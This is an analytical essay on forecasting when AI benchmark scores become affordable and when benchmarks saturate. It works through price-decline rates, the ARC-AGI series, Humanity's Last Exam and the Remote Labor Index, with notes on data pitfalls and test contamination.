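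Price trends occasionally changed abruptly, but not often or drastically enough to ruin the forecasts overall. Using more past data reduced the errors, as expected if rates of improvement are fairly stable. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there was less data to judge by. Expert forecasts have sometimes been worse. For several decades, they underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by roughly a factor of three.

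Farmer and Lafond's test makes the method look better than it is in one respect, because they decided which technologies were improving by looking at their whole history, which a forecaster at the start could not have done. The 13 technologies they excluded include crude oil, whose price showed no clear trend, and nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster who believed in 1970 that the cost of nuclear power was trending down would have made a bad forecast, and the test doesn't count it.

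AI prices may also be harder to predict. The technologies in the study are fairly stable products, while a threshold price is the lowest price among a changing list of models. It stays flat for months and then drops, sometimes by a factor of ten in a week, and normally distributed shocks with constant variance describe that pattern poorly. The advice to use as much past data as possible also assumes a steady rate of change. The oldest AI data come from before reasoning models, and often from the early period when a score's price was falling steeply.

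### One score against the average

The price of reaching a single score can fall much faster than average. The price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, from 30 cents to $0.0004 a question. At the average rate of 13× a year, that fall would have taken 31 months. The price after 18 months would have been about $0.0067, roughly 16 times the actual price.

(There is some doubt about the starting point. Roodman and Bye call the first model o3 and date its release to 31 January 2025, and Tabarrok repeats the name. But OpenAI released o3-mini on that day, and the full o3 came out in April. The date therefore points to o3-mini. If the example really starts with the full model in April, the same fall took about 15 months, and the yearly rate was about 180× instead of somewhat more than 80×.)

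The price of a new score falls steeply at first, which explains part of the gap. If the price had followed Roodman and Bye's pattern, it would have fallen about 130-fold to $0.0023. That is still nearly six times the real price, and the pattern comes partly from the same data, so this isn't an independent test.

With the worked case's error bars, this fall is 1.9 standard deviations faster than the forecast, and a fall at least this fast should happen about one time in 25. It isn't strong evidence against those error bars, because writers tend to pick impressive examples to showcase. At the other extreme, Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of 1.7× a year for the lowest GPQA Diamond scores, and at that rate the same 30 cents would have become 14 cents. The price for a buyer's own task could fall at any rate between these, so an average of 13× is a reasonable centre for a forecast but little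 help in deciding how wide its range should be.

### What breaks a trend

A change can shift a price once or alter the rate at which it falls. A one-time shift causes a limited forecast error. If a new kind of model needs five times as many tokens for the same job and prices then keep falling 13× a year, the job becomes affordable ln(5)/ln(13) years, or about seven and a half months, later than forecast. The error from a lasting change in the rate grows the further ahead the forecast goes. If the fall slows from 13× to 5× a year, a hundredfold fall takes 13 months longer and a thousandfold fall 19 months longer.

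Reasoning models brought both kinds of change. They raised scores abruptly, which created new thresholds with short price histories, and they used far more tokens per answer, so token prices no longer tracked task prices. A forecaster who had fitted token prices up to mid-2024 would have had no data on the new pattern. Restarting the series when reasoning models appeared would have been sensible, but a new series has few points, and the uncertainty in the drift grows as *m* shrinks. With four past quarters instead of 12, the standard deviation of a two-year forecast in the worked case rises from 1.8 to 2.4, and the two-in-three range for the price widens from a factor of 6 either way to a factor of 11.

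#### An inflated first price

The random-walk estimate of the drift uses only the first and last prices, so any distortion in the first price biases the estimated rate. If the first company to reach a score charges three times the competitive price, and the premium disappears within a few months, a price that would otherwise have fallen 13× in a year falls 39×. Over three years, the same premium raises the measured rate only from 13× to about 19× a year.

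Early buyers pay the premium, but it disappears only once, so a forecaster who includes that drop in the annual rate assumes that it will happen again every year. If a benchmark has enough thresholds to compare, a backtest can show whether starting the price series a few months later gives better forecasts.

#### Providers that disappear

Most threshold studies record the lowest price so far, so they leave out the price increases that follow when a cheap host drops an old model. Suppose a host that sells a model at 10 cents shuts it down, and the next cheapest way to reach the same score costs 25 cents. The recorded price stays at 10 cents, although nobody can buy at that price any more. If prices fall 13× a year, they take about four months to return to 10 cents. A backtest that scores forecasts against the recorded price would miss this increase.

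A related problem is hindsight in the data. The WeirdML cost series applies prices from the summer of 2025 to models from earlier years. This makes little difference for closed models, whose prices rarely change, but an open-weight model may have cost more when it was new. A backtest on this series isn't quite a test of forecasting, because a forecaster in 2024 couldn't have used prices collected in 2025. Zhu's data are better suited to backtesting because each price has the date the archive captured it. They contain 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, recovered from archived web pages.

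### Testing rival curves on held-out data

A good fit can also mislead in the choice between a straight line and a curve, because a more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used forecasts to choose between them. It covers capability scores, but the same test would work on prices.

The team took four measures of AI capability and fitted eight kinds of curve to each one:

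- a straight line,
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest,
- a line with a bend wherever the data favoured one,
- five curves that speed up over time, from a gentle one to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

They fitted each curve to the early data only, measured how well it predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated this. They chose in advance to compare the curves on forecasts up to six months ahead. To check that no single model release had decided the result, they dropped observations one at a time and checked whether a different curve predicted best. They also repeated the analysis with several ways of selecting models, because companies that release models more often can appear to be making faster progress when they aren't.

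| Measure | Accelerated? | Best forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | yes | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a log scale | yes | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| An index built from mathematics benchmarks | yes | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| An index built from WeirdML | no | one straight line |

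On the three measures that accelerated, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the two straight lines, so the test supports a faster rate but can't determine exactly how fast, or whether the rate is still rising. The curves soon diverge, because two straight lines imply a single change of speed while a hyperbola implies that progress will keep getting faster without limit.

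WeirdML may differ from the three measures that accelerated because its models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed an acceleration. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

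The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because the researchers divided the models into reasoning and non-reasoning types in 2026, when they already knew that the distinction mattered. Holding back data prevents a curve from being fitted to later scores, but what the researchers have learned can still affect which curves they choose. In early 2024 nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because none had come out yet. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change.

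#### The newest readings

The index that Epoch AI used has continued to rise since April. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has no maximum, and individual scores have no absolute meaning, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

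In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter had put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and listed GPT-6 Astra as the previous leader at 169. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new benchmark results can shift the scores of old models, which probably explains GPT-6 Astra's higher score. The gain from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 was five points on the November scale, and comparing 174 with Lee's 166 would overstate it as eight.

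A gain of five points in just over two months is still fast. The trend Epoch AI had measured since September 2024, about 14 points a year, would have given two to three points in that time. The four backtests on GPQA Diamond show that a single release above the trend doesn't establish a new one, and the trend would look slower if the next leading model came out six months later.

A high index score is also a poor guide to whether a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A buyer could therefore correctly forecast when a score of 174 will become cheap without knowing when work of that standard will become cheap.

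## Forecasting when a benchmark is saturated

A forecast of saturation should predict both when models will reach the score ceiling and when that score will become affordable. ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle benchmarks, is good for testing such forecasts because ARC Prize publishes the cost of many of its runs and models have saturated all three versions since the end of 2024.

### The procedure

1. Decide on the ceiling *c*, the highest score a perfect model could get.
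2. Convert the record scores to logits, measure how fast they rise, and extend the line until it reaches 95% of the ceiling.
3. Choose a price limit, such as what a person charges for the task.
4. Divide the price of the top score by that limit, and add the time the price needs to fall that far.

Answer keys contain mistakes, so a benchmark's ceiling has to be estimated, and several models sharing the same top score is a useful sign of where it lies. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between June and November 2026 that all scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version. Ten models are unlikely to stop at the same score unless something is odd about the last tasks, so 98.5% is a sensible estimate of the ceiling.

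With a ceiling *c* and a record score *s*, the logit becomes ln(*s*/(*c* − *s*)). If it rises by *g* a year, then

years to the ceiling date = (2.94 − ln(*s*/(*c* − *s*))) / *g*,

where 2.94 is the logit of 95%. Suppose the record is 70%, the ceiling is 98% and *g* is 2. The ceiling date is then about a year away. If the top score will cost $30 a task by then and a person charges 50 cents, the familiar 19-month wait at 13× a year puts the affordability date about 2.6 years away. If the record-setting model already costs less than the limit, there is no wait.

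### ARC-AGI-1

Each ARC-AGI-1 task gives a few pairs of coloured grids linked by an unstated rule, and the solver has two attempts to produce the right output for a new grid. Two people scored 97% and 98% on one set of these tasks, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*, but the best language models took four years to get from 0% to 5%.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI at a low compute setting and 87.5% at a high one. The high setting cost about $4,500 a task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task. To match the human price, the model's price would have to fall 900-fold. At a 13-fold drop each year, that would take 2.7 years, until August 2027.

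A year after o3-preview, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, ARC Prize called this a 390-fold improvement in efficiency. If the cost kept falling at that rate, it would reach $5 a task about 1.1 years after o3-preview, in early February 2026.

| Date | Cheapest model with at least 87.5% | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high setting | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
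| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think preview | 87.5% | about $44, provisional |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

The price fell below $5 by 19 February 2026, the release date of Gemini 3.1 Pro according to Intelligibberish's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Doubles Reasoning Performance, Retakes Benchmark Crown* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes ARC Prize's figures for the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier that month, may have brought the price below $5 first, because it scored 69% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The later Opus 4.8 scored only 62% on that test but 88% on ARC-AGI-1, at 67 cents a task.

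The forecast at 13× a year was 18 months too late, and the one at the observed rate was almost exactly right. The second forecast was easier to make, though, because it started from a December 2025 price and looked only two months ahead. Starting from that price, $11.64, and assuming 13× a year would have given April 2026, which is also a good forecast. Once a price is within a factor of two or three of the limit, the assumed rate has little effect on the forecast date.

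The first price was also inflated. At the high setting, o3-preview made 1,024 attempts at each task, against six at the low setting, and used 172 times as much computing to gain 12 points. Nobody would have kept paying for a score of 87.5% obtained that way. A forecaster who suspected this in December 2024 would have expected the price to fall by much more than 13× in the first year, but would have found it hard to say how much more.

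Both dates fell in the same month. A model scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, which is about the highest score possible, and cost a tenth as much as a person.

### What o3-preview cost

Reported prices for o3-preview at the low setting differ by a factor of more than seven because OpenAI never sold the model. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize knew that the test had used 33.5 million tokens for 100 tasks at the low setting and 5.7 billion at the high one, but it had to use another OpenAI model's price per token.

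| Borrowed price | Per million tokens | Low setting, per task | High setting, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price in March 2025 and to o3-pro's on 10 December 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. It seems to have missed a row in its table, which still gives $167 a task for the low setting on 400 public puzzles. That works out at about $600 per million tokens. At o3-pro's price of $80 per million, it would be $22 a task. The often-cited figure of about $3,000 a task for the high setting is close to the one in the o1 row.

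The following year's improvement looks much larger with the borrowed price than with the corrected one. In November 2025 GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% at 67 cents a task, three points below o3-preview's low setting. Aigazine compared this with the borrowed price of $200 and reported a 300-fold improvement in a year, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called "nuts". With the corrected price of $27 the improvement is 40-fold, which is much less surprising but still three times the average rate.

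The $27 figure is better because o3-pro belongs to the same generation as the tested model and ARC Prize now uses it, but it is still an estimate of what OpenAI might have charged. If costs fall 13× a year, using $600 rather than $80 per million tokens delays the forecast affordability date by about nine months.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the straight line

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder tasks. At least two members of the public solved each task, and the average test-taker scored 60%.

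| Date | Model or system | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | $1.17 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | not listed |
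| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | not listed |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not listed |

The figures for late 2025 come mostly from ARC Prize (2025). Poetiq is a startup whose software has a model write, test and correct a small program for each puzzle. The software added 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. Two months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored another 23 points higher at about a thirtieth of Poetiq's cost.

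ARC Prize's list of results gives scores but no costs from June 2026 onward. However, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July at a slightly higher cost than the earlier leaders.

The post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025) describes successive models on ARC-AGI-1 as lying on one straight line when score is plotted against the logarithm of cost, except for Google's Gemini 3 models. If that were generally true, every gain in score would come from spending more, and the price of a given score would never fall.

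On a single date, a straight line relating score to the logarithm of cost can predict scores well. On ARC-AGI-2 at the start of December 2025, a line from Gemini 3 Pro to Poetiq's system rises 14.5 points for each tenfold increase in cost. It predicts a score of 37.4% for Opus 4.5 at its price, and the model scored 37.6%. For the winner of ARC Prize's own contest, a specialised system that cost 20 cents a task, it predicts 22%. That system scored 24%, though on a different hidden set of tasks. The line fits all four systems to within two points, although their designs are very different and their costs span a 155-fold range.

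The December line relating cost to score no longer held in February. At 96 cents a task, it gives a score of 32%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% at that cost. Reaching 77% along the December line would have cost about $1,200 a task.

The same test can be run on ARC-AGI-1, starting from GPT-5 mini (54.3% at 12 cents) and GPT-5 (65.7% at 51 cents). Both results come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The Opus 4.8 costs and scores come from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

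| Model | Cost per task | Score on the GPT-5 line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.03 | 43% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | $0.67 | 68% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $0.49 | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $11.64 | 90% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.52 | 66% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | $1.04 | 71% | 92% |

The post was right that OpenAI's larger models followed a straight line from August to December 2025. But the smallest model was far below that line, and everything from 2026 is far above it. A single model's curve isn't straight either. On ARC-AGI-2, going from low to medium effort gave Opus 4.8 nine more points for 42% more money, while going from medium to high gave it less than half a point for another 15%. A straight line is reasonable for filling gaps in the frontier on a single date, but it predicts the next frontier poorly.

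### Why the ceiling date is harder to forecast

ARC-AGI gives three chances to test the second step of the procedure, and it fails badly on two of them.

The ARC-AGI-1 record rose from 0% to 5% in the four years to mid-2024. To extend a straight line through the logits of those scores, a forecaster has to replace the 0% with a small number, because the logit of 0% is minus infinity. With 0.5% the line reaches 95% in 2034, and with 0.1% it gets there in 2030. A forecast made after o3-preview would also have been poor. The record went from 87.5% to 90.5% in 2025 and reached 95% two months later, but the 2025 pace on the logit scale would have put that in early 2028.

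Extrapolation worked better on ARC-AGI-2. A straight line in log-odds through Grok 4's 16% in July 2025 and the Gemini 3 Deep Think preview's 45.1% in November reaches 95% at the end of August 2026, and GPT-6 scored 95.0% on 2 September. But Deep Think was an unreleased preview with a provisional cost, so a careful forecaster might have used Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% instead. That line reaches 95% in June 2027, nine months after GPT-6 did.

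ARC-AGI-3 is the most extreme case. It replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal by trying things. On 1 May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The record rose to 7.8% in early July, 30% in late July and 99.9% at the start of September. Even extending the steep line from May to early July would have predicted a score of 95% only in mid-November.

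ARC Prize, which knew the benchmark well, was also surprised. It had expected models to need many more moves than people even after learning to win, but it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

The ceiling date is harder to forecast than the affordability date because it depends on a model that doesn't exist yet, and a single release can raise scores most of the way to the ceiling. Scores near zero are very weak evidence of how far away that release is, because a model that almost understands a game and a model that doesn't understand it at all both lose. Once a model reaches the ceiling, a forecast of the affordability date can start from that model's known price, which several companies have a reason to undercut. Before then, it also includes any error in the predicted ceiling date.

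The date a benchmark reaches its ceiling can also depend on the test software. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up that keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning between moves, but at most 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only its own notes.

Before reasoning models existed, David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated benchmark scores from the computation used in training, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Over a tenfold increase in computation, the average error was 6 percentage points for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. Averages have also been easier to forecast in newer results. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, rose fairly steadily through 2026, while ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped from under 1% to 99.9%. But training computation has become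 a weaker guide, since a model can now score higher by thinking longer. For example, o3-preview's scores at its two settings differed by 12 points with no extra training.

### Saturated but still expensive

Unlike ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-3 did not become cheap as soon as a model saturated it. In September, the cheapest ARC-AGI-3 run above 95% was GPT-6 Astra's at maximum effort, which scored 98.6% and cost $17,332.

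(Lower effort cost more. The same model with reasoning switched off scored 96.7% for $23,457, probably because it needed more moves, so a buyer who picked the low setting to save money would have paid a third more for a slightly worse score.)

ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, or about $17.78 per finished game. The model's cost per game would match that only if the hidden test set held about 975 games. If the set holds between 50 and 100, the run cost between $173 and $347 a game. That price would reach the human level between July and October 2027 if it fell by a factor of 13 each year, or between April and June 2027 at the faster rate Roodman and Bye found for new scores.

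These dates depend on using a person's pay as the limit. ARC Prize also calculates the cost of the electricity a player's brain would use, which is 0.067 cents a game. Using that as the limit makes the date about four years later. The energy figure is interesting for comparing minds, but it doesn't help someone decide whom to hire.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index

Two other benchmarks are still some way from saturation. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% without tools in February 2026, and Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

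The logit of the record rose by 1.95 a year over that period. At that rate, the record would reach 95% in late October 2027 if the ceiling were 100%, but the ceiling is almost certainly lower. In 2025 FutureHouse, an AI-for-biology lab, estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. If wrong answer keys limit a perfect model to 85%, Fable 5.2 is much closer to the ceiling than its score suggests, and the projected saturation date moves up to April 2027. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October. A forecaster would do better to start a new series with HLE-Diamond than to guess the original exam's ceiling.

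The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design, video and data work. Its score is the share of projects in which judges find the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

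| | Humanity's Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting record | 8%, January 2025 | 2.5%, October 2025 |
| Record in November 2026 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Yearly rise in logits | 1.95 | 3.2 |
| Forecast date for 95% | October 2027 | November 2027 |

On this scale the freelance benchmark is moving faster, although its score is much lower. Its forecast is very uncertain. The same calculation in September, when the record was 21%, would have given March 2028, so one release moved the date by four months. It is also unclear whether 95% is possible. A second professional given the same brief wouldn't always match the first one's work, so a skilled human may score well below 100%, and nobody knows how far below.

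Cost data are sparser for these two benchmarks than for ARC-AGI. The median freelance project cost about $200 when a person did it, which sets a natural limit on the price of a model's work. Artificial Analysis's average of $26.54 a task for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort is a rough guide to the model's cost. If each attempt at a project cost that much, an acceptable result would cost about $64, a third of the human price. But freelance projects often take a person a day or more, and if each attempt cost four times as much, an acceptable result would cost $257. In either case, the client would have to inspect two or three deliverables to get one good one.

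### What a saturated benchmark says about the real task

High scores can come partly from familiarity with the test. Chollet and colleagues, who run ARC-AGI, believe this happened with its first two versions. Their test software gives the model only grids of numbers, with no reference to colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers, so ARC data must have been well represented in its training. They can't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped.

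Higher scores on public tasks than on hidden ones suggest that models may have memorised some of the public tasks. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on three quarters of the public ARC training puzzles, and at the low setting it scored 82.8% on a public test set and 75.7% on a hidden one. *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Poetiq found many models do significantly worse on hidden tasks. The sets may also differ in difficulty, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

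A change of format lowered scores far more. Opus 4.8 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-1, about 72% on ARC-AGI-2 and roughly 1.4% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games. All three are meant to test how well a solver handles something new, and people find all of them manageable. Treating the 92.5% as a measure of general problem-solving would have led to a badly wrong forecast for the games.

Gemini 3.1 Pro led ARC-AGI-2 by a wide margin in February 2026 but did less well on ordinary work. *Gemini Takes the Lead* gives it 40% on GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 57% and the open-weight GLM-5 at 45%. The users Mowshowitz quotes mostly found it very clever at single questions but erratic at longer jobs.

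There is also good evidence that performance on work tasks has improved in the same months as benchmark scores. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, up from GPT-5.1's 17.6%. It also scored 70.9% on GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that it scored 68.4% on spreadsheet models of the kind junior bankers build, up from GPT-5.1's 59.1%. OpenAI ran both work evaluations itself. The Remote Labor Index is stronger evidence because it uses projects that clients had paid for, and scores on it rose sixteenfold in the year in which models saturated ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

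Models also failed on new formats only briefly. Four months after the best model scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, another had nearly finished it, on hidden games and with fewer moves than most people needed. That would be hard to explain if the earlier ARC scores had come only from memorisation. ARC Prize still doesn't regard a saturated ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general intelligence, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work lacks.

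Benchmark scores and useful work have risen together, but a saturated benchmark no longer helps a buyer choose between models. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 score 93.8%, 93.3% and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, but Fable 5.2 succeeds on freelance projects about twice as often as either of the other two.

How well a saturated benchmark score predicts performance on real work probably depends on the kind of work. ARC Prize argued at the end of 2025 that AI can reliably automate a task when the model has the relevant knowledge and something can check the answer. Software with good tests meets both conditions, as does almost every benchmark, because a benchmark needs a way of marking answers. Much office work meets only the first. The date when a coding benchmark saturates may therefore be close to the date when AI can automate a programming team's work. Where only a senior colleague can judge the results,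 the saturation date is better treated as the earliest plausible date for automation, with the cost of the colleague's time included in the price limit.
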